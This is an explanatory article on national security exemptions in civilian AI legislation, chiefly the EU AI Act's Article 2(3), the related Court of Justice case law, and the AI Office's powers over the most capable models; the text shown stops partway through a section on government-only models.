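# National security exemptions in civilian AI legislation

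## What a national security exemption does and what it is said to guarantee

Most laws on artificial intelligence (AI) govern civilian products and services, such as software that ranks job applications or a chatbot that answers customers. The most wide-ranging of these laws have a national security exemption, a clause that keeps military, defence, intelligence or other national security activity outside the law's rules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has one, as does the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU. Canada's government also included one in the AI bill it introduced in 2022.

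These clauses matter more because much of AI is dual-use, meaning that one system serves both civilian and military or intelligence purposes. This is especially true of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which companies build into many products. A model that finds security flaws in a bank's software can find them in a foreign ministry's. An exemption does less in law than it may seem to. Its legal effect determines whether one can infer from it that security agencies, not civilian regulators, will take charge of such a model if it becomes strategically decisive, that is, able to change the balance of military, intelligence or cyber power between states.

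### Why legislators leave security uses out

The oldest reason for the exemption is sovereignty, since states closely guard their control over defence and intelligence. In the EU, that control also limits what the legislature may do. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states, and *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, relies on that article to justify the exclusion. The boundary of that national competence is disputed. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) describes a long contest in which governments mark off an area as off limits and the EU's Court of Justice attaches conditions to it. US state legislatures face a different limit. Under the federal Constitution they cannot regulate the federal government's own operations, so no state AI law could govern how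 the Pentagon runs its systems.

Legislators also point to the separate law that armed forces already have. Recital 24 treats public international law as the better framework for military AI. *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (Cheverton 2025), written for the Atlantic Council think tank and sponsored by the AI company PrimerAI, notes that the law of armed conflict covers AI in military operations and that different parts of the US security community have their own frameworks. This justification depends on the separate law being adequate. A witness before Canada's parliament objected that the country's security agencies were openly interested in AI for facial recognition, surveillance and border security, while no clear framework governed how they developed or used it (openparliament.ca).

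Another argument for exemption is secrecy. A civilian AI law works largely through disclosure, requiring companies to register systems, document them and report accidents. Cheverton observes that a register could easily leave out algorithms developed for defence, but that listing the commercial models they are built on might still help a hostile reader. Secrecy alone supports something narrower than a full exclusion, because a legislator could keep the information confidential and leave the duties in force.

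### Four ways to draw the line

Exemptions differ in what takes a system out of the law.

- The test may be purpose: the EU AI Act's *Article 2* leaves out AI systems that someone sells or uses "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever that someone is.
- The test may be the user: Canada's bill, as the law firm Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) sets it out, left out any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister or the head of the intelligence service.
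- The test may be the type of system: the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products whose text Springlex (2024) reproduces, leaves out products "specifically designed to process classified information".
- The law may shield information and leave the product in: the Cyber Resilience Act also frees companies from supplying information whose disclosure would harm essential security interests.

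The form of the exemption matters most for dual-use systems. Under a purpose test that includes the word "exclusively", a model sold to both an army and a bank stays under the civilian rules for the bank's use. Under a test based on the type of system, whether those rules apply is settled at the design stage. An exemption that only shields information leaves every system under the law but limits what the regulator can see.

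Because the Canadian exclusion depended on direction or control, a defence minister could have widened it by taking charge of another project. The clause gave the minister no means of doing so, and a contract or some other statute would have been needed.

### An exclusion is not a power

The Canadian clause, like the EU's, is a scope exclusion, an exemption that limits where a law applies but gives no other body a power. A grant of power authorises a named body to order, forbid or inspect something. People easily confuse the two because both put the words "national security" into an AI statute.

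An invented example shows the difference between what an exemption does and what it is said to guarantee. A country passes an AI law under which companies must test powerful models before selling them, and a civilian regulator may halt the sale of an unsafe one. Section 4 reads, "This Act does not apply to the intelligence services." Two years later, a company with only civilian customers trains a model that can break into well-defended government networks within hours. The country's generals want to have the model and keep it from their rivals.

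Section 4 lets the intelligence service license the model and use it without the checks a hospital would have to make. It does not let the service order the company to hand the model over, delay its release or turn away foreign customers, because it puts no duty on the company. The company's civilian sales remain under the Act. Unless another statute applies, the civilian regulator is the only public body with legal power over this strategically decisive model.

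The legislature might also add a section 5: "The director of intelligence may forbid the release of a model that endangers national security." This section grants a power and specifies who may act, what they may do and to whom. Sections 4 and 5 work independently, so the legislature could pass either one without the other.

In real countries, the powers that matter usually come from statutes other than the AI law. The essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025) argues that existing US law is already enough for the government to take control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. It lists export rules for dual-use technology, the power to classify research, and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in an emergency. Its author disclaims legal expertise and took the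 list from chatbots, so the essay is poor evidence that any of these powers would survive a court challenge. It does show where such a power would have to come from, and nothing on the list is an exemption in an AI law.

European law is similarly cautious about reading powers into security clauses. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states protect essential security interests, notably in the arms trade. A recital to the EU's firearms regulation, in a text from the Council of the EU, restates the Court's position that a state cannot depart from the treaty merely by invoking those interests and must show that the departure is necessary. This concerns a government's freedom from EU rules, which is a separate question from its power over a company. But if a state must justify even that freedom, an exclusion alone is a weak basis for giving orders to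 a private developer.

An exclusion can also leave no one in charge of an area at the level of government that made the law. Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, reports that no single EU institution has authority to track AI systems funded by the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for military research, after a project ends. National ministries may do so, each under its own rules.

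### Three kinds of public body

"The government" taking control of AI can refer to three kinds of body, and the distinction between them is crucial. A security agency is a military, intelligence or signals body, such as a defence ministry or the US National Security Agency (NSA). A civilian regulator, such as the European Commission's AI Office, enforces AI rules for the market or the public. A civilian department with security powers falls between the two; it is a non-military ministry that can act on national security grounds. The US Commerce Department is the standard example because it administers export controls on technology with military uses.

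Evidence that a state restricts AI for security reasons does not by itself show that its security agencies are doing the restricting. The Commerce Department, for example, can stop a company from offering a model abroad for security reasons without an order from any security agency. The department and the security agencies may also be rivals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, described the department in 2026 as deciding who got access to the most powerful model in the world while fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge.

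Civilian regulators can lack power too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI there have the power to act on what they find. In such a country, a security agency might act first because no civilian office has the power to.

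### The claim and its three parts

The strongest version of the claim is that states exempt security uses from civilian AI law because they mean to keep the decisive uses for themselves. On this view, civilian regulators oversee AI while it is mainly a commercial product. Once a model can shift the balance of power, it falls under the exemption, which guarantees that security agencies will act before any civilian office does.

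The historical half of this claim has serious defenders. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) holds that governments have brought every dual-use technology that materially alters state power under their authority in national security applications. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, traces the same pattern from private armies to missiles and supercomputers, and expects AI to follow. Both accounts need qualification. The first covers only security applications, and a state can have full authority over its army's use of a technology without controlling civilian trade in it. This is roughly what happened with cryptography. Leicht cites it as a case where states failed to lock a technology down, though he thinks AI is easier to control because it depends on large, visible data centres.

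Taken apart, the claim contains three statements:

1. Security uses escape civilian rules.
2. Security agencies gain authority over civilian AI.
3. Those agencies will in fact act first.

Where an exemption exists, security uses mostly escape civilian rules, though less completely than the wording suggests. Cheverton calls the boundaries of such exemptions "porous" for dual-use technology because rules for general-purpose models change what is on the market, and so what the military can buy. Other laws may also apply to exempt uses. Vogiatzoglou argues that EU data protection law still applies where a security system uses personal data that private companies first collected.

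A national security exemption does not by itself give an agency authority over civilian AI. The exemption relieves the agency of duties to a regulator, while authority would impose duties on companies. There was therefore no contradiction in the invented country having the exemption without the authority.

Legal authority also would not determine who acts first. An agency with the power to act may not learn about the model in time, may prefer to use it quietly and leave it on sale, or may find that a civilian department has already acted under an older statute. Governments can also act without legal authority. Leicht writes that the US administration began steering model releases with no laws on the books, by telling developers that it wanted to be involved, and that the developers complied. "No laws" is too strong, because the export controls on one of Anthropic's models that he describes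 later in the essay rest on a statute. If companies comply with requests, the legal text is a poor guide to who ends up in charge.

The weaker claim that exemptions make a security takeover more likely still stands. An agency free of civilian rules can gain experience with advanced models early and out of the regulator's sight. Leicht describes how this could become self-reinforcing, because once the important information is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide. This mechanism is plausible, but it falls far short of guaranteeing a takeover, and it depends more on classification and access than on the exemption clause.

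### Who has a stake in the answer

For people who fear that AI regulation concentrates power, the guarantee would be close to a worst case. The law would bind companies and citizens but not the army, and would put the companies at the army's disposal when it counted. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel warns that terms such as "threats to national security" are so vague that an AI statute would hand a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka". But in his own example, the Pentagon's threats against the AI company Anthropic over its contract terms, the Pentagon drew on a supply-chain provision from a 2018 defence bill and the Defense Production Act. Blocking an AI law would have removed neither. His worry is about grants of power, old and new, and an exemption is the wrong clause in which to look for them.

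Others hope that early civilian rules will prevent military control later. Leicht wants Congress to pass at least a minimal law soon, because legislatures that act in a crisis tend to give the executive more power. He cites the PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001. If exemptions guaranteed a security takeover, this effort would be wasted, because every such law would give way in the crisis it was meant for. If they do not, the effort can succeed, but only where the law specifies who may restrict a model and on what terms. A statute that regulates chatbots thoroughly but omits those terms leaves the older security powers unchanged. The podcast host Wiblin (2026), who has long argued for government oversight of AI, similarly argues that "more" or "less" government control is too crude a scale for judging the Pentagon dispute, because it matters how the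 government gets involved and to what end.

### Four questions for every case

Four questions test the claim against a particular law or event.

1. What does the law exclude, and who decides? A clause may turn on purpose or on the user, and the decision may fall to a minister, a court or a regulator. It may even fall to the company: Vogiatzoglou expects that in the EU much will depend on whether developers find it worthwhile to build separate systems for security customers.
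2. What rules remain in the excluded area? They may include the law of armed conflict, data protection law, procurement standards or internal directives. Another witness on the Canadian bill, also on openparliament.ca, asked parliament to state outright that existing laws still bound the exempted military users, because silence left the matter uncertain.
3. Who can restrict a civilian model on security grounds, and under which law? An answer has to name both the body and the provision.
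4. Who acted when it was tested? A security agency, a civilian regulator or a civilian department with security powers may have moved first, with or without clear legal authority. In some places no test has come yet, and the answer is that nobody knows.

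## The EU AI Act's exclusion of military, defence and national security uses

The EU AI Act applies to companies that sell AI in the EU and organisations that use it there, and its rules get stricter as the risk rises. It bans a few practices, including, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. For "high-risk" systems, which include much policing and border technology, it requires documentation, risk management and an assessment before sale. Article 2(3), which is three sentences long, exempts military, defence and national security uses from all these rules. Governments fought hard for this exemption, and lawyers still disagree about whether it fits the case law of the EU's Court of Justice.

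### The wording, phrase by phrase

*Article 2 Scope*, published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, contains the full wording of the exclusion and the article's recitals. Under the exclusion's opening words, the Act does not apply to "areas outside the scope of Union law". This limit would hold without those words, because the EU has only the powers that its treaties confer, and the wording does not specify where that limit lies.

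The same sentence protects the "competences of the Member States concerning national security". A competence is the authority to legislate and act in a field. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state alone, and the Act neither changes that nor adds to the states' authority. A government that wants to stop a company from releasing a model therefore still needs a national law that allows it to do so.

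The second sentence excludes AI systems "where and in so far" someone sells, supplies or uses them for the listed purposes. This wording ties the exclusion to the activity, so the Act can apply to one sale or use of a system and not to another. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) likewise base the exclusion on the purpose or use of the system, regardless of who carries out the activity.

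The exclusion requires an "exclusively" military, defence or national security purpose, which can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, a single civilian customer would bring the system under the Act for all users, including the army. On a looser reading, each sale or use counts separately, so an army's use is exclusively military even if banks run the same product. Recital 24 supports the looser reading because its last sentence places a system sold for civilian purposes outside the Act when someone uses it for military ones. Recitals guide courts but do not bind them, so the strict reading remains possible but unlikely.

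The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it also covers private firms. In the European Commission's example, a private operator that runs live facial recognition on behalf of an intelligence agency is exempt, as is the agency itself. The phrase also means that a defence ministry is not exempt merely because it is a defence ministry. If it used AI to screen applicants for a civilian accounts office, it would have to argue that the purpose was defence.

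The third sentence excludes systems that are not sold or put into service in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service could rely on this exclusion to buy analysis from a foreign company that runs the software on servers abroad.

The second and third sentences of Article 2(3) exclude only AI systems, while the exclusions for scientific research and pre-release testing elsewhere in Article 2 cover "AI systems or AI models". The Act places separate duties, enforced by the Commission, on companies that put general-purpose AI models on the market. On a plain reading, a developer keeps those duties even if many armies use its model. A model built for a single defence ministry is a less certain case, because the opening words of Article 2(3), about areas outside Union law, might cover it.

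Recital 24 justifies the exclusion by the treaty and, for military uses, by international law. It also cites the operational needs of national security work and "specific national rules applicable to those activities". But the exclusion applies even if a state has no such rules, and it is equally broad whether the state's intelligence law is weak or strict.

### One surveillance system, three users

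Suppose a company in a member state builds a system that matches faces in live camera footage against a watchlist. The steps below are based on the Act as adopted in 2024, assuming its high-risk duties are in force. Governments were negotiating changes to the Act in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*.

The company first sells the system only to its country's intelligence service, which uses it to follow suspected foreign agents. The Act applies to neither the company nor the service, so the company does not have to document or assess the system, and the service can scan a railway station without the prior approval that police would need under the Act. National intelligence law may still require a warrant.

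The service then lends the system for a month to the border police, who scan the main square of a frontier town for suspected human traffickers. The Act applies from the first day, because under Recital 24 even temporary use for law enforcement or public security brings a system within its scope. As the body using the system for the new purpose, the border police must make sure that it complies, and the European Commission adds that they must check this before they switch it on.

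Under Article 25 of the Act, a user who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the duties of its provider, meaning the company that developed it and put it on the market. Border police who borrow a live facial recognition system from an intelligence service are plausibly in that position. These duties are a heavy burden for the police, who did not build the system and need documents that the company never had to write. The police are also subject to the ban on live facial recognition, which allows it only for listed aims, such as finding suspects of certain serious crimes, and in principle only after a judge or an independent authority has agreed. The company still has no duties, since it sold the system solely for an excluded purpose. The intelligence service probably has none either, as a free loan between public bodies is hardly a commercial supply.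 Nothing in Article 2(3) or Recital 24 requires the service to tell a civilian regulator about the loan.

Calling an operation counter-terrorism would not by itself let border police claim the exclusion, which would depend on the operation's real purpose. The European Commission places police work within the Act, including protection against threats to public security. Frontex, the EU's border agency, could not make the argument at all, because the Commission counts the EU's own security agencies as covered.

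Finally, the company sells the system to a city for its municipal police. The company is now the provider of a system that has both excluded purposes and civilian or law enforcement ones, and it must make the system comply with the Act before the sale. The city becomes a deployer, which the Act defines as an organisation that uses a system under its own authority, and is responsible for how its officers use it. The ban prohibits the officers from running the system live to catch shoplifters, even if the sales contract allows it. The intelligence service can continue using the system as before, because Recital 24 preserves its freedom to use a system that the Act otherwise covers.

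Under the exclusion, a company with both civilian and military or national security customers may sell all of them a system that complies with the Act. Whether it does so is a commercial decision. Vogiatzoglou, writing on Verfassungsblog, concludes that such companies will have to build at least two systems, one compliant and one not, but the exclusion does not require this.

### How national security entered the text

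When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The member states later added national security. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) that seven other groups endorsed, compares the proposal with a compromise draft by Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, where governments negotiate laws. The Slovenian draft added "or national security" and cited Article 4(2) as the reason.

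The final text went further by adding "defence", dropping "developed" and making the exclusion depend on sale, supply and use. It also settled a question ECNL had raised about the early drafts, whether they covered a private firm that built military AI without a government contract. Because the exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", such a firm is outside the Act as long as it sells only for the listed purposes.

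Vogiatzoglou traces this breadth to the proposed ePrivacy Regulation, a set of rules on the confidentiality of electronic communications. In 2021 the member states tried to add a national security exception covering both public and private bodies, and she describes the AI Act's clause as almost a copy of it. The timing supports her view that governments were responding to the Court of Justice, which had ruled against several of them in October 2020 in cases on the existing ePrivacy directive.

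The best evidence on who pressed hardest for the exclusion is *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), an investigation based on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. According to the minutes of 18 November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed France. An anonymous source on the Parliament's side called the exclusion one of the toughest battles and said that Parliament lost it.

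These minutes show that France defended the exclusion and had eight allies. They do not show that the idea came from France, and the Slovenian draft had already excluded national security a year earlier. The minutes reveal little about motives, and the French government did not answer the reporters' questions. Recital 24 gives the stated reasons for the exclusion.

Police forces also lobbied, but mostly for changes other than this exclusion. *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, quotes an internal document in which an informal network of senior police officers took credit for changes to the Council's position on definitions, remote biometrics and exceptions for law enforcement. These exceptions loosen the Act's rules for police without removing them. For instance, police forces register their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that the public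 cannot see. Article 2(3), by contrast, exempts military, defence and national security uses from the Act entirely.

### La Quadrature du Net and the duties of private firms

The disputed case law began with challenges to British, French and Belgian laws on telephone and internet records. These laws required telecoms companies to store data on who contacted whom, when and from where, for everyone's communications, or to pass it to the intelligence services. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, was among the challengers. Several governments argued that EU law did not apply because the laws' purpose was national security, which Article 4(2) left to the member states.

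The Court disagreed. According to its own summary, *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), a national law that requires telecoms providers to keep data or forward it to security agencies falls within the ePrivacy directive, whatever the law's purpose. Vogiatzoglou therefore reads the national security exception as covering only purely governmental activity. The Court can review a state's actions once the state imposes duties on private firms in a field that EU law governs.

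EU law applied, but the judges left states considerable room, even for mass automated surveillance under conditions. A state facing a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" may order providers to keep everyone's data. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, and a court or an independent body must be able to review it with binding effect. In the same circumstances, the state may also have software analyse the traffic and location data of all users.

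The judgment also gave the EU its first definition of national security. It covers the state's essential functions and society's basic interests, and it includes preventing and punishing acts, such as terrorism, that could gravely destabilise a country's constitution, politics, economy or social order. The European Commission repeats the definition in its guidelines and notes that the Court has since excluded road safety and the organisation of the courts from it.

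The AI Act still covers police work for public security, so it matters how public security is distinguished from national security. The Court distinguishes them by the nature, seriousness and specific circumstances of the threat. Serious crimes fall under public security, as do ordinary tensions and disturbances, even when they are serious. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) discusses a later judgment, which added that a state needs sufficiently concrete circumstances to invoke a national security threat.

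That works tolerably well for a judge reviewing a past surveillance order, but badly for a company deciding whether its new product needs an assessment. Vogiatzoglou points out that EU law defines public security in nearly the same terms as national security, by reference to fundamental interests of society and the functioning of institutions, so much of the difference depends on how severe and how near a threat is. No one can know that about future threats when a system goes on sale, and a tool for finding bomb-makers might serve national security one month and routine policing the next.

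### Does the clause break with the case law?

Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's national security exclusion conflicts with the case law of the EU Court of Justice. The Court confined the national security exception to purely governmental activity, while the Act also exempts private firms. The Court's case law is part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above ordinary legislation, so she suggests that it would arguably override the Act. She expects that a future ruling could bring the exclusion into line with the case law.

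The two texts do conflict, but the last step of the argument is open to doubt. In 2020 the Court interpreted an existing directive and decided that it covered telecoms providers even when they acted for security purposes. A legislature passing a new law may give it a narrower scope, and the EU has no general duty to regulate every AI system that a private contractor runs for an intelligence agency. But the legislature cannot override the Charter of Fundamental Rights or the treaties, and the AI Act does not attempt to.

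The rulings do more to weaken the governments' justification for the exclusion. In the telecoms data cases, governments argued that Article 4(2) of the treaty put every security-related activity beyond the EU's reach, and they lost. So for private firms, the breadth of Article 2(3) looks like a political choice rather than a treaty requirement, and a later legislature could choose differently.

Vogiatzoglou also thinks the clause may matter less in practice than its wording suggests. Security agencies often lack the money and skills to build AI and depend on industry. If their suppliers also want to sell to police forces or cities, their products come under the Act anyway, and a separate unregulated line may not be profitable. She adds that avoiding the Act would bring little benefit, because its requirements are basic and contain many exceptions for law enforcement.

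This argument is persuasive for ordinary analytical software but weaker for products whose main buyers are security agencies. ECNL cites Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It was nominally for national security alone, but customers allegedly also used it for law enforcement. The argument also leaves out the Act's bans. If the Act applied to an intelligence service that wanted live facial recognition in the streets, it would impose much more than basic quality requirements. Rising defence budgets also weaken the argument, since a larger military market makes it more worthwhile to build a product for armies only.

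### Data protection and human rights law in the excluded area

Article 2(7) does not affect EU data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation, which covers companies and most public bodies, and the parallel directive for police both exclude national security. But the limits that the Court set in 2020 apply to both exclusions. Vogiatzoglou argues that data protection law therefore still applies to a security system that uses data from private companies. She extends the point to data that police first collected, and the Charter applies wherever data protection law does.

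Human rights treaties apply even where EU law does not. Every EU member state is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no exclusion for national security, and to the United Nations covenant on civil and political rights. A person whom an exempt system has wrongly flagged as a terrorist could in principle rely on both. The Council of Europe's AI convention exempts national security from its own rules but refers its parties back to these obligations.

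People who work with the Act disagree about how much the exemptions will matter in practice. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer interviewed by Maggiore and colleagues, expects them to have little effect, because national constitutions protect fundamental rights even where the Act does not apply. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches legal and ethical questions of AI in Brussels, replied that such oversight usually starts only after the violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain. Secrecy strengthens her point, because few people can challenge a system they do not know exists.

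The gap is larger for strategically decisive AI. Data protection law applies to AI that processes personal data, but a system that searches foreign networks for software flaws may not need any. It also does not have to single out anyone whose rights a court could protect. The remaining law is strongest against surveillance of people and does little to limit cyber weapons.

### What critics fear and what governments have done

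Civil society groups objected to the clause from the first drafts. ECNL argued that no one can say in advance which technology serves national security exclusively, since developers do not build one system for drug cases and another for bomb threats. It warned that a state could revive practices the Act bans by giving them a security purpose. Its counter-proposal kept a narrow exclusion for military operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy. It contained no blanket exemption for national security and would have required states to justify each exception as necessary and proportionate.

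Prabu and Wisniak, who both work at ECNL, call the clause a "free pass" and collect cases to show how governments might use it. The cases are a mixed lot:

- Spain refused to release the source code of BOSCO, software that decides who gets help with electricity bills, and cited national security. In 2025 its Supreme Court rejected that reason and ordered the government to give access.
- Serbia, which is not an EU member, refused a request for access to a welfare algorithm on the same ground.
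- Hungary criminalised participation in Pride events and used facial recognition on protesters, which may breach the Act's ban. It has not invoked the exclusion.
- France deployed AI cameras to monitor crowds at the 2024 Olympics, but justified them as a matter of public security.

None of these governments relied on Article 2(3), and the Spanish and Serbian systems are older than the Act. However, the two welfare cases show that officials will stretch "national security" to cover a benefits calculation, which is far outside the Court's definition. There is no documented case yet of a government using the clause to avoid the Act, although secrecy would make one hard to find.

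Maggiore and colleagues go further, claiming that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance at demonstrations. The claim is too strong, given the Commission's view that police uses remain covered by the Act. It would become true only if a state declared the policing of a protest a national security task and no court overturned that decision.

### Military AI that the EU pays for

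Another worry is that AI developed for armies could pass into civilian use. Besliu notes that no EU body tracks the results of the European Defence Fund, and describes two projects that the fund supports. FaRADAI, an 18-million-euro project involving the German defence company Hensoldt, develops AI that adapts to military settings where data is scarce. EU-GUARDIAN, a 13.5-million-euro project led by the Spanish company Indra, automates the response to cyber incidents on military networks. Both companies also make dual-use products. Indra, for example, markets IndraMind for defence operations and civil infrastructure.

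Recital 24 of the Act addresses dual-use systems, contrary to one expert's claim that the Act does not explicitly do so. Even brief civilian use brings a military system under the Act. The timing of checks is a harder problem. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights network EDRi argues that checking a system when it is released for civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data or what assumptions they built in.

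The Act also exempts development work on civilian AI systems until their release. But a civilian developer knows from the start that it will have to document its training data, whereas a military developer may have trained on classified material that it cannot disclose. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify argues that defence systems are still governed, because procurement and certification standards are mandatory in practice. However, those standards are written for military use, and a system that meets them may still fail a test for bias against job applicants or travellers.

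The danger is still a forecast, as Besliu's article contains no example of a system from the fund being put to civilian use. Hensoldt told Besliu that nobody has deployed its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. The Commission's spokesperson described the fund as an instrument for defence research and development that "does not go further than that", which leaves any later checks to the member states.

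### Guidance and rulings since 2025

The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 are the main official interpretation of the clause. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also do not explain how to resolve the central conflict. One paragraph extends the exclusion to private operators working for the state, and the next quotes the Court's rule that a national security purpose "cannot render EU law inapplicable".

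No ruling by the Court of Justice on Article 2(3) was publicly known by December 2026. Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) describes the first references to the Court that invoke the Act, which concern Article 86, on a person's right to an explanation of a decision. A Bulgarian court has asked whether software that simulates road accidents counts as high-risk, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement action under the Act's bans a year after they took effect in February 2025.

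In related areas of law, the Court and its advisers have kept to the 2020 position. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, describes the Court's latest judgment on Hungarian immigration cases as strengthening people's right to know why the state considers them a threat. Hungary's immigration office must follow the security agencies' opinions without learning the reasons for them.

Two 2026 opinions by advocates general, whose advice does not bind the judges, come closer to the question of who can restrict a company. In one case, the Estonian telecoms firm Elisa Eesti had applied to use equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, and the authorities refused on security grounds. According to the Court's press release, *Advocate General Ćapeta* (2026), the opinion advises that a state may exclude a manufacturer's equipment in this way if the decision rests on a specific assessment of the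 risk rather than general suspicion, is subject to judicial review, and is proportionate to the threat.

The other opinion concerns Lithuanian companies that lost the chance to win public contracts over alleged ties to hostile foreign entities. *Avocat général Biondi : l'exclusion des marchés publics pour des raisons de sécurité* (2026) advises that each state chooses the body that assesses its security needs. That body may even bind other public offices if it examines each case individually and gives reasons that a court can review.

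Neither case is about AI, but both show how a European state restricts a private company on security grounds, by passing a national law that gives a named authority the power to refuse. A government that wanted its intelligence service to be able to hold back a civilian AI model could try the same method, but it would have to defend each decision as proportionate.

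## The EU AI Office's powers over the most capable models

The AI Act gives power over companies to a civilian regulator, not to any security agency. A general-purpose model sold on the open market is still covered by the Act if it is also useful to armies, for example because it is good at breaking into foreign networks. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, may question the company that sells the model, test the model, have the company take it off the EU market, and impose fines. These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. By early December, the Commission had only sent questions.

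### Which models carry the extra duties

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has basic duties under Article 53. The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* lists these as technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps), according to the consultancy DATUREX's copy of Article 51. The developer must evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks, including those that arise during development. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and the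 hardware it runs on against attack, which helps national security by making theft by a foreign intelligence service harder. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

The extent of the regulator's powers depends on the definition of systemic risk. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* reproduces the definition, which covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and have a large impact on the EU market through a model's reach or through foreseeable harm to such things as public health, public security or society as a whole. A model that can break into hospitals and power grids easily meets this definition, so the ability that makes it strategically decisive is also a reason for the civilian duties to apply.

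The definition of systemic risk lists public security but not national security. Vogiatzoglou argues on Verfassungsblog that the two are hard to separate, which helps the Commission here. But the Commission would struggle to call a purely strategic concern a systemic risk to the EU, for example if European governments feared only that a rival's army would buy the model.

### From questions to a recall

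The Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the main powers in *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*. Cornelißen's (2026) overview, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, gives the level of the fines under Article 101.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
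| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it | The Article 91 information is insufficient, or the aim is to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request that the company comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company has had a chance to respond |

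The Commission may fine a company that refuses access, answers misleadingly or fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93, so these powers are stronger than the word "request" suggests. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first, and the Commission can make commitments the company offers there legally binding.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not repeat this condition for withdrawing or recalling a model, which is a much harsher step. A court would probably still expect the Commission to show that a ban was proportionate.

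The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets the procedural rules that determine how deep an evaluation can go. The Commission may demand a model's source code, its weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It may also require the company to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A regulator testing whether a model can attack European infrastructure has good reason to want this, because a record of its questions would reveal which attacks it is worried about.

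The same rules allow the Commission to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and a first look at the evidence suggests that the company has broken the Act.

This emergency power may be open to challenge. The Commission adopted the rules under Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which authorise it to set procedures for evaluations and fines. Neither provision mentions blocking a model. A developer could argue that procedural rules cannot create such a power, and the Commission would presumably reply that Article 93 already contains it.

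The emergency power also requires an apparent breach. If a company has tested, documented and secured its model properly, the Commission has no ground for interim measures, even if military officials are alarmed by the model. An export control authority, by contrast, can restrict a product whose maker has done nothing wrong.

These powers all concern the EU market, and none would let the Commission give a model to a European army or forbid its sale in Asia. Withdrawing a strategically decisive model from that market could even make Europe less safe, because attackers elsewhere would still have it, while European companies would lose a tool for finding their own security flaws.

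### Models that only a government can use

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems but not models. The harder case is therefore a developer whose only customer is a government, and whether the AI Office's powers apply to it depends on which government that is.

A US company that supplies a model only to the Pentagon does not need an exemption from the model rules, because they apply to models placed on the EU market. According to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, "making available on the market" means supplying a model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, which the company has not done.

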